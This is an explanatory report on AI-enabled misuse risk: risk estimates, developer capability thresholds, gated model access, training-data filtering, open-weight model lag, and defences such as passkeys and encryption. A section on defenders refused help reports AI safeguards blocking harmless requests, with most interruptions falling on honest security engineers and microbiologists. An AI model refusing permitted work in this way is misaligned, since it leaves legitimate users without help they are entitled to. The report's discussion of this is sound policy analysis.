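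The numbers are not very reliable, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on them. Only nine of the 43 experts they invited took part, and those nine estimated only one case, ransomware against small firms. For the other cases, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts. In the ransomware case, which both groups estimated, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were much larger than the model's, in places more than ten times as large. In the two cases where AI seemed to reduce risk, part of the reduction probably arose because the language model's ranges were too narrow.

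The human experts' disagreements are more informative. Ransomware gangs usually work through affiliates, partners who carry out the attacks with the gang's software. Some experts thought the main obstacle for a newcomer was getting accepted as an affiliate, not learning to hack. LockBit, one of the best-known gangs, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to do without a gang, particularly in countries with weak police, perhaps by reusing old, public ransomware code. The first group doubted this, because victims take a threat more seriously when it comes from a gang they know.

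The experts also disagreed about how many attacks each criminal would attempt. AI could take over the slowest technical work, but a gang might hold back for fear of attracting the police. If organisation is the limit, making hackers more skilful will add few attacks until somebody solves that problem too. But a reputation matters mainly to criminals who need victims to believe a threat, so skill may be the tighter limit for those who steal money or sell data.

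*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a shorter account of the same project, reports that the hardest step for attackers can change. Without AI, they failed more often at gaining extra privileges on a computer than at moving from one computer to another, but with late-2025 AI the reverse was true. The last column of this section's opening table could go out of date in the same way.

The account also notes that the models treat the factors as independent, hold defences fixed, and have not yet been checked against real incidents. One reader suggested asking experts how much damage to expect, since attacks might increase sharply once they became profitable, and multiplying averages would miss that. The modellers' best argument for their method is that it exposes each assumption to criticism. Engineers who first calculated the risk of nuclear accidents in 1975 got many figures wrong, but they correctly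 identified minor faults as a major source of danger, four years before such faults caused the accident at Three Mile Island.

The method works least well for attacks that a shortage of capable attackers has prevented entirely. If unskilled people never attempt an attack today, the numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and multiplying zero by any improvement still gives zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking a uranium plant's control systems. To forecast such an attack, a modeler has to estimate the absolute number of attempts with no past cases to start from.

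### A proposed common threshold

Anterola and colleagues use a similar multiplication to propose minimum thresholds shared by all AI companies, where a threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. They calculate that giving the public sufficiently unrestricted access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview, through an ordinary paid service, would add about $68 billion. About $50 billion of that would come from low-skilled, high-volume crime such as phishing.

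The researchers acknowledge the weaknesses of their estimate. The $500 billion could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose the amounts for each type of crime to add up to $500 billion. The large share for low-skilled crime is therefore partly an assumption. They also assumed that defenders get no benefit from AI, although defensive AI is probably most advanced against low-skilled crime. If it prevented three-quarters of the extra low-skilled crime, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

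Another weakness is that the model treats extra attacks as a fraction of those that already happen, so it assumes that the number of criminals still limits how many attacks occur. If AI agents ran attacks by themselves, the number of attacks could depend instead on how much computing power the criminals had.

Under the proposed threshold for cyberattacks, which does not rely on the dollar figures, a company would have to add safeguards once its model could complete "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated network, within a fixed computing budget. To keep one lucky run from triggering this requirement, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success in any number of attempts is enough to meet that condition. They would need to set a minimum success rate, such as 5%, which they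 avoided because any particular figure is open to dispute. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

### Thresholds defined by who gets help

The leading developers already have their own thresholds, and they mostly define those for biological weapons by the kind of person a model would help. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording of these thresholds.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
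|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help to expert-backed teams seeking damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices creating known threats | Enabling an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, or a model that does all the work itself |
| Google DeepMind | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe harm | None |

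A model crosses one of the lower thresholds when it makes the shortage of trained people noticeably less protective. OpenAI measures this against the tools available in 2021, which helps reveal gradual erosion. If developers compared each model only with the one before, every step might look harmless while the total became large. OpenAI's "novice" also has a basic technical background, which is more training than many participants had in the trial of 153 novices.

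Developers have found it hard to tell when a model crosses these lines. OpenAI had no definite evidence that GPT-5 met its lower threshold but treated the model as if it did, as a precaution, and did the same with GPT-5.5. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident about its own lower threshold. It added that many models already gave "significant help" on a literal reading of the upper threshold, and that it would probably revise the wording.

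In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower threshold. Its latest judgement, in November, was that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the upper one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that Anthropic's tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

OpenAI's lower threshold pairs novices with known threats, and its upper one pairs experts with new threats. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI tested a case between the two, a novice looking for a new threat. It asked two leading experts in pandemic science to seek dangerous ideas from a version without safeguards, using simple prompts like those of someone with no special knowledge. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts"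 into creative threats. In another test, the model ran several weeks' worth of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI said it had not yet decided what result would be worrying.

Cyber thresholds differ more. OpenAI's lower threshold applies when a model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and its examples include automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A model could endanger small firms with poor defences well before it could carry out such attacks. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without having set a threshold. Two months later GPT-5.5 triggered OpenAI's formal safeguards, while Mythos Preview, which did better on "The Last Ones", triggered none under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview anyway, although no published threshold required it to.

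### Three ways to count the shortage

A planner who accepts that the barrier is wearing away can treat it as worthless from now on, count it at its current strength, or rely on it until a set date while watching for a specific sign that it has failed. Treating it as worthless follows the cryptographers' habit of assuming a capable enemy. Most small organisations count it at its current strength, usually without thinking about it.

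In an invented case, a break-in would cost a firm $500,000. While capable attackers are scarce, the chance of a break-in is 1% a year, so the expected yearly loss is $5,000. Once the shortage ends, the chance rises to 20% and the expected loss to $100,000. Good protection costs $20,000 a year, takes the first year to install and then stops every break-in. The table gives the firm's total expected cost over five years.

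| How the firm counts the shortage | It ends after one year | It ends after three years | It lasts all five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As worthless: buys protection now | $105,000 | $105,000 | $105,000 |
| At today's value: buys once attacks rise | $185,000 | $155,000 | $25,000 |
| Until a set date: buys after two years, or once attacks rise | $185,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |

Each approach works best in one column. Counting the shortage as worthless works best if it is about to end, and counting it at today's value works best if it lasts. Setting a date in advance does well in between, but helps little if the date is too late. At the doubling time that AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow more than thirtyfold in two years, so a date two years away is much too late for cyberattacks.

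If a warning sign reliably appeared a year before the shortage ended, the firm could match the lowest cost in every column. The sign must come before the harm, so a rise in break-ins at small firms would be too late. An open-weight model that completes an attack on a simulated company network at a price criminals can afford might be early enough. The test must also specify what tools the model has, since the small model that found all nine planted flaws with expert-built tools found few or none without them.

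The other cases need different signs. For minority languages, purchasing records might show security agencies moving from trials to regular use. For scams, compounds might stop recruiting people for the early conversations, or fraud in Finnish might grow faster than fraud in English. For biological weapons, a sign would be novices reaching a success rate agreed before a trial, though this would probably come late. Bulk data analysis has no good public sign, because an agency could start using models to read everything it holds without outsiders noticing. It would therefore be safer to write the rules as if the agency already had enough analysts.

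The size of the harm matters as well. A firm can survive one bad year and buy protection afterwards, but nobody can undo an epidemic. Where a single failure would be intolerable and defences take years to build, it makes sense to plan them as if the shortage of capable attackers gave no protection, even though it still stops most novices. The defences should be adequate even if a biology student turned out to be both willing and able to attack, but this doesn't require treating every student as a suspect. A Mongolian speaker in China who assumes the barrier is worthless has no protection to buy, and may only be able to say less on the phone.

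Dates and signs work only if people keep to them. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* says that companies can easily reinterpret a loosely worded threshold when it becomes inconvenient, and a planner can postpone an expiry date just as easily. Publishing the date, the test and the result that would count as failure makes such changes harder to hide.

### Warnings that did not come true

People have warned for more than 20 years that amateurs would soon be able to kill on a large scale. A report from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, quotes President George W. Bush's warning of February 2004 that small groups of fanatics with "a single vial of a biological agent" could threaten great nations. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) lists the danger from amateur biologists among the field's "myths". It cites a 2003 article that said the home molecular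 laboratory was "not far off", and one from 2008 that asked readers to imagine almost anybody of average intelligence creating new organisms in a garage. No amateur has since caused mass casualties with a biological weapon. Sceptics argue that people who worry about AI are again mistaking access to information for the ability to use it.

The record counts against the boldest forecasts. Righetti cites a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs in that period, but nothing happened on the scale that most people imagine from such a forecast.

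A record without attacks is much weaker evidence about rare events. If the true chance of a catastrophic attack were 10% a year, the chance of 20 years without one would be only 12%. At 1% a year it would be 82%, and at 0.15% it would be 97%. Two decades without an attack are therefore good evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, but they barely help distinguish 1% from 0.15%, which are Righetti's estimates with and without capable AI. Those decades also came before the AI whose effects are in question. Righetti notes that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, has warned that a quiet past is weak evidence about whether such predictions are accurate.

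The sceptics' record is worse outside biology. Amateurs known as script kiddies did get hold of hacking tools and use them, perhaps because a program can supply almost all the skill its user lacks. It is still unclear whether AI can do the same for laboratory work. The trial of 153 novices gives the sceptics some support, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect.

Past warnings were also hard to learn from, because few of them included a deadline. Bush said that the threat would last "for decades to come", so a year without an attack could not prove him wrong. Lugar's experts gave a probability and a deadline, so others could later judge that their estimates were probably too high. An expiry date on a barrier can be checked in the same way. If the date passes and novices still fail the agreed test, the planner can set a later one and put less trust in whoever proposed the first.

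## Restricting access to capable models, and how long that lasts

Developers can improve their models and still try to keep capable attackers scarce by withholding dangerous skills from people who would misuse them. If a model will do an expert's work only for customers its developer trusts, an unskilled criminal still has to find a human expert. But this doesn't make any target harder to attack, so the 50-person firm stays safe only until somebody else offers the same skill to anyone.

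Developers mostly restrict help with hacking and biology. The abilities behind the other three harms are too ordinary to withhold. People buy chatbots to translate messages, summarise files and hold conversations, and anyone can download a model that does all three reasonably well in widely spoken languages. Czybik and colleagues used small models of this kind to write their personalised phishing emails. Governments can also find another supplier, as the Pentagon did when it signed agreements with eight other AI companies.

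### One model sold in two versions

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Somebody still had to fix each flaw, and users had to install the fixes.

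In June Anthropic began selling one underlying model as two products, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anyone could buy Fable 5, but when a user asked about certain sensitive topics, an older and weaker model answered. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model this capable.

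Anthropic has kept the arrangement for its current models. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that developers consider a similar approach for AI agents that operate biological software, giving trusted users access for safe and defensive work before opening such tools to everyone.

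Selling two versions to different groups of users gets around Schneier's objection that developers cannot remove the dangerous ability and keep the useful one. Safeguards can fail, but a company that runs the model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban accounts and fix what went wrong. It permanently loses those options once it publishes the weights.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

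A developer that intends to publish a model's weights has to limit the model beforehand. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The model had become steadily better at hacking during development, although nobody had set out to teach it that skill. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) writes that Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in the training data and to security tasks among the model's practice exercises. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

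Moonshot then used an in-house test to measure the effect on a model's ability to build working attacks on real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, test version that kept the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
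| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model fails on 19% of tasks, twice the test version's 9.5%, which might frustrate an attacker who needs to exploit one particular flaw. A criminal who can move on to the next flaw would succeed only about a tenth less often, and he could avoid that loss by downloading DeepSeek's model instead.

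The effect was probably small because so much of hacking is programming. K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, and a model that good at writing software can presumably work out much of what Moonshot deleted. If so, deleting the same material will have less effect on each stronger model.

Filtering may work better in biology, where more of the danger lies in particular facts that a model can't easily deduce. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of about 7 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, did no worse at unrelated tasks, and were far harder to retrain for harmful purposes than models with conventional safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* still recommends combining filtering with other protections.

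Their models were small, though, and Moonshot's experience is a reason to doubt that the result will hold for much larger ones. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that capable AI agents may help users recover some of what a developer has filtered out. And a model that knows little about dangerous microbes is less useful to people who develop vaccines against them. A developer can avoid that problem by vetting users instead of filtering.

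### How far behind open-weight models are

Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months. By September the Chinese company Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with no meaningful safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete attacks without human help. They published their analysis through Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but a US government testing centre also examined GLM-5.3 and ranked it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

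Several groups have estimated the usual delay by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used indexes of general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI) and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) covered only hacking.

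| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag is shortest on the day a leading open-weight model comes out and grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3.

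The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers of open-weight models may be tuning them to the public tests, deliberately or not. Kimi's 64-day lag on a general index could therefore understate how far behind the best closed models an attacker would find it.

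There is no clear trend in these estimates. AISI's estimate for hacking is two to three months shorter than the one it made for 2025. For general ability, the dated list in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI cautions against applying its results to other abilities.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that came out five months after a closed model of similar ability. On hacking tasks that both solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for V4-Pro. An attack that is too expensive to be worthwhile with a closed model may become profitable once an open model of similar ability is released.

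### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the period before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". She argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that society should use this time to prepare because restriction cannot last.

Toner's argument depends on the difference between the best model at a given time and a fixed level of ability. Training the best model costs more every year, so a government could keep track of the few companies able to build one. But someone who wants to break into a power grid needs only a model that is good enough, and the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this delay was a year or less for general ability.

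Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI ability would likewise have to cover more people every year, and would stop fewer of them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

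Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and requiring safeguards to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. She does not reject these measures entirely. She favours delaying open release of the most advanced abilities for months or years, provided that people use the time to adapt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already made a similar case for combining adaptation with limits on the models.

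Besides delay, Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Suppose a firm needs a year to install good protection and open-weight models are six months behind closed ones. If the firm starts when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, it will be exposed for six months. To avoid that, it has to start six months before any model has the ability, so it needs a forecast as well as a delay.

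Biological defences can take years to build, so they need an even earlier start. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving such help. The trial of 153 novices found no clear benefit from the models of mid-2025, so she may have dated the buffer's start too early. That error would do little harm if the work takes years anyway. Biology may also allow more time after an open-weight model arrives, because attackers would still have to do the laboratory work.

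Toner acknowledges that the buffer could be too short. A new technique might suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, or society might have to deal with several new threats at once. Her strategy also assumes that defenders will respond to a warning, but firms that are slow to install even routine security updates probably won't use the extra months to prepare.

### Defenders who are refused help

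Safeguards also interrupt honest users. Anthropic set those on Fable 5 cautiously and said that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Because attackers are rare, even a low rate can mean that most interruptions affect honest users. If safeguards trigger in 40 of every 1,000 sessions and only one of the 1,000 involves an attacker, at least 39 of the 40 interruptions affect honest users.

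The interruptions also fall more heavily on security engineers and microbiologists, who may ask about software flaws or viruses all day, than on most customers, who never do. Anthropic has since changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms substantially, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. But loosening a filter can let more harmful requests through unless the filter also gets better at distinguishing them from harmless ones.

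Vetting is meant to solve this problem by letting specialists through. It works better for a hospital group or a large software company, which has a legal department and a public record, than for a volunteer who maintains a small program. That volunteer may be the only person who would ever fix the program. Developers who do not answer reports of flaws, like most of those Carlini and colleagues contacted, are unlikely to apply for access to a restricted model.

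One company's refusal may also send customers to a less careful competitor. For example, the life-science platform rerouted its sensitive questions after Anthropic blocked a request.

### Whether open release helps defenders more

Some developers and researchers think open-weight models protect more people than they endanger. According to AISI, an organisation can run one without sending data to an outside company, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Maier reports that Moonshot argues open models help teams check old code that seldom gets a security review, and that new abilities should spread gradually. Moonshot also said K3.1 Pro was weaker at hacking than closed models that had been on sale for at least three months.

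The technology company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the risk-management group SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He points out that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both may be right about the defenders they have in mind, since Hugging Face, unlike most hospitals, employs AI engineers. A hospital is more likely to benefit from an open model if a supplier builds it into software the hospital already uses.

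GLM-5.3 partly tests the warnings about open release. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3 came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more security incidents from such models, but not the disaster some people had predicted.

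The PHP flaws and a series of other serious vulnerabilities followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He now thinks that "fine" may understate an expensive and turbulent period for the software industry. In the same month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, work that once took specialists weeks. Lambert replies that finding a way to exploit a flaw is only one stage of an attack, and that an attacker must complete the others before anyone is harmed.

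The lack of a disaster after GLM-5.3 counts against the most alarming predictions. But it is weaker evidence of what would have happened in April, because defenders had spent about five months using Mythos Preview to find flaws by the time GLM-5.3 arrived. A month is also a short time to judge by, since victims may take longer than that to notice a break-in.

Project Glasswing concentrated on critical software, so its head start did little to protect obscure programs. When GLM-5.3 arrived, those programs had much the same flaws as in April. If their users have escaped attack so far, it is probably because attackers are still busy with other targets.

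## Defences that still work against a skilled attacker

Defenders who have a few months before criminals can download a capable model can decide how to use that time by asking whether each protection they rely on would still work if every attacker had an expert's help and unlimited patience. Most protections that pass this test lie outside the AI model. The Frontier Model Forum calls these "societal safeguards", to distinguish them from the refusals and filters that developers build in.

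Some everyday protections fail immediately. Looking for bad grammar doesn't help against a fraudster whose model writes fluently. Being too small to be worth an attacker's time, which Manheim calls "secure-by-apathy" in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, stops being a protection when software can be used against small targets too. Speaking a rare language gives no privacy from the police once they no longer need an interpreter.

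A company that relies on analysts to read every security alert also fails, even if the analysts are excellent. Suppose they can check 200 alerts a day and the company's software raises 150. If cheaper attacks increase the number of alerts to 1,500 a day, the analysts will leave 1,300 unread, and a serious break-in may be among them.

These protections still stop some attacks today, so nobody needs to abandon them. The measures that work against a skilled attacker also have weaknesses, mostly that they cover too few people.

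### Sign-ins and payments

The best protection against a fake website is a sign-in that works only on the genuine one. When someone sets up a passkey, their phone creates two linked numbers, keeps one secret and gives the other to the website. At each later sign-in, the website sends a random number, the phone signs it using the secret, and the website checks the signature. The browser tells the phone the address of the site it has opened. If the phone's owner opens a perfect copy of their bank's website, the phone finds no secret for the copy's address and sends nothing, even if the owner is fooled. Security keys, small devices that plug into a computer, work the same way.

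*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) analyses more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Google's summary of the research compares three extra sign-in checks.

| Extra check | Automated attacks stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
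| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Text-message codes worked less well when attackers put in more effort, so they had protected people partly because attackers were short of time. Security keys worked equally well against all attackers. People who buy security keys may be unusually careful, and Google has an interest in the result because it sells them, but the way the keys work gives good reason to believe it. Questions about personal facts did far worse, stopping as few as 10% of hijackings that began with phishing.

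The main weakness of passkeys is account recovery. If a website accepts a text-message code from someone who has lost their passkey, an attacker can claim to have lost it and then only needs to get the code. Manheim expects criminals to automate attacks on weaker kinds of two-factor authentication, so a firm that already uses one of them may have to switch to a stronger kind.

A passkey also doesn't protect a victim who signs in to the real bank and sends the money willingly. Companies try to prevent this by confirming large payments through a second channel, such as a phone call. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong grew suspicious of a message asking for secret transfers, but was reassured by a video call with several apparent colleagues, all of them fakes, and sent about $25 million. The call didn't protect the company because the fraudsters had chosen this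 second channel themselves. Confirmation works against a skilled attacker only if the employee calls a number the company already had, and preferably if the payment system also holds the money until a second person approves. Evidence for this measure comes mostly from cases like Arup's, and busy staff tend to skip the call unless the system forces them to make it.

Banks can also delay unusual payments. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A fraudster can wait three days, so a delay helps only if the bank or a relative uses the time to change the victim's mind. That may be difficult after weeks of romance-baiting. Delays also annoy customers whose payments are genuine, which discourages banks from delaying payments often.

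Liability rules give banks a reason to accept that annoyance. In the same month, Britain began requiring banks to reimburse most victims who are tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half. The receiving bank is the one that can notice a mule's account, and before the rule it usually had little to lose by ignoring one. American law generally requires banks to refund transfers that a thief makes, but not those that victims are tricked into making.

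It is too early to say how much fraud the British rule has prevented. According to the trade association UK Finance, cases of this kind fell by 20% in 2024, to about 186,000, while losses fell by only 2%, to £451 million. The rule applied for less than three months of that year, so most of the fall must have had other causes. The rule covers only payments within the UK, so it largely doesn't protect a victim who buys cryptocurrency and sends it abroad.

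### Software with fewer flaws to find

In older programming languages such as C and C++, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. Attackers have exploited such mistakes for decades to take over computers. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of them, mostly because their compilers reject code that might contain one. This defence works even against the best experts because it removes the flaws they would exploit.

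Google's Android team began writing most new code in memory-safe languages around 2019. Memory mistakes made up 76% of Android's known vulnerabilities that year and 24% in 2024, according to Google. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't fall just because other flaws became more common. The team left most of the old code alone, since flaws in old code become rarer as people find and fix them.

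Rewriting the world's remaining C and C++ code in memory-safe languages would be slow and expensive, though AI may make it cheaper. Memory safety also doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic, such as forgetting to check whether a customer is allowed to see an invoice.

Some flaws will always remain in software, but programmers can limit what an intruder gains from one by separating privileges. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied this to OpenSSH, a program administrators use to control computers remotely. They put the few tasks that need full control of the machine into a small, simple part, and gave almost no privileges to the much larger part that handles connections from strangers. An intruder who takes over the larger part can do very little. They judged that this design would have limited the damage from flaws found earlier in OpenSSH.

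A small firm can apply the same idea by making sure that the receptionist's account cannot install software or open the payroll, and by keeping a backup that nobody can erase over the network. The separation has to leave an intruder no route from the receptionist's account to the payroll. The AI models that took over AISI's simulated networks completed long chains of steps, so adding more steps of the same kind delays such an attacker only a little. Staff often dislike these limits, and administrators tend to grant exceptions and forget to remove them.

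Automatic patching installs fixes without anyone having to remember. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the fix, including many in British hospitals. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* recommends that companies keep fixing known flaws and prepare for more persistent attackers.

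Patching can't protect against a flaw that has no fix yet, and automatic updates can cause damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Large organisations therefore prefer to test updates first, which gives attackers more time. A small firm with no one to test updates is probably safer installing them immediately, or paying a supplier to run its software.

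Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in widely used software. Together, the seven competing systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. Models have improved a great deal since then, as Project Glasswing showed. Repair still lags behind discovery, because a maintainer has to check that each fix works and breaks nothing else.

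Little of this advice is new. Schneier on Security notes that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, admitted this about their own recommendations, many of which senators heard at the 1998 hearing on L0pht's claims. Organisations have had almost 30 years to adopt measures that work. Their failure to do so suggests that slow adoption is a bigger problem than any technical weakness, and AI may do little to speed adoption unless suppliers build the protections in.

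### Messages and records that an agency cannot read

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys to a message. The company that carries the message sees only scrambled data, so it cannot hand over the readable text. An agency that has only the scrambled data cannot read it either, even with many more analysts or an AI model that understands every language.

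In 2016, a federal grand jury in Virginia subpoenaed records about users of Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Signal could supply only the dates when an account was created and last connected, partly because it encrypts messages and partly because it had chosen not to keep lists of contacts or groups. Other encrypted services may keep records of who writes to whom, which can reveal a great deal.

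Encryption does not protect a message if police seize the phone it is on or infect that phone with spyware, or if someone in the conversation passes the message on. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, but the operator looking for Uyghur fighters in Syria obtained the contents of more than 100 WhatsApp groups, presumably because somebody had joined them.

A government can also forbid encryption or make a company weaken it. WeChat has no end-to-end encryption, so Mongolian parents could get it only by leaving the app that everyone else used. Democracies have applied pressure too. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British users optional end-to-end encryption for their online backups, after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access.

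A company that never collects a record cannot sell it, lose it or hand it over. The *Chatrie* case began when police investigating the robbery of a credit union asked Google which phones had been nearby. In December 2023 Google announced that it would move location history from its own computers to users' phones, so that it could no longer answer such requests. Deleting old records on a fixed schedule gives similar protection against searches an agency has not yet thought of. But the phone apps that supply data brokers collect locations because they can sell them, so without a law, their users have to trust each company to limit what it collects and keeps.

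Restrictions on buying data would protect people whose records already exist. If an agency needed a warrant to buy someone's location history, it would have to persuade a judge that it had good reason to suspect that person. Hiring more analysts would not get around this, because the rule limits whose data they may see, however easily they could read it. But the rule works only if the agency obeys it or outsiders can find out when it doesn't.

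In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219–199 for such a rule. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2025 Montana became the first state to impose a similar limit on its own police.

Since then the question has become part of the dispute over Section 702, the foreign surveillance law. In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, the privacy group EPIC asks Congress to close the data-broker loophole and to require a court order before officials search for Americans' messages. Common Dreams quotes campaigners who say that bipartisan bills with such reforms are before both chambers.

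Congress has passed neither the reforms nor a long renewal. In April 2026 the House voted 235–191 to extend Section 702 for three years without requiring warrants for searches about Americans, according to Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026). The bill faced trouble in the Senate over an unrelated ban on a digital dollar. The law lapsed on June 12. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, celebrated the lapse in McKinney's *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (2026).

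SC Media reports that collection can continue under a court's approval until March 2027, so the victory changed little in practice. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) says that intelligence chiefs asked Congress in November to restore the law. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, while advocacy groups objected. The matter was still unsettled on November 18. If Congress renews the law that way without a warrant rule, reformers will lose their best opportunity to demand one.

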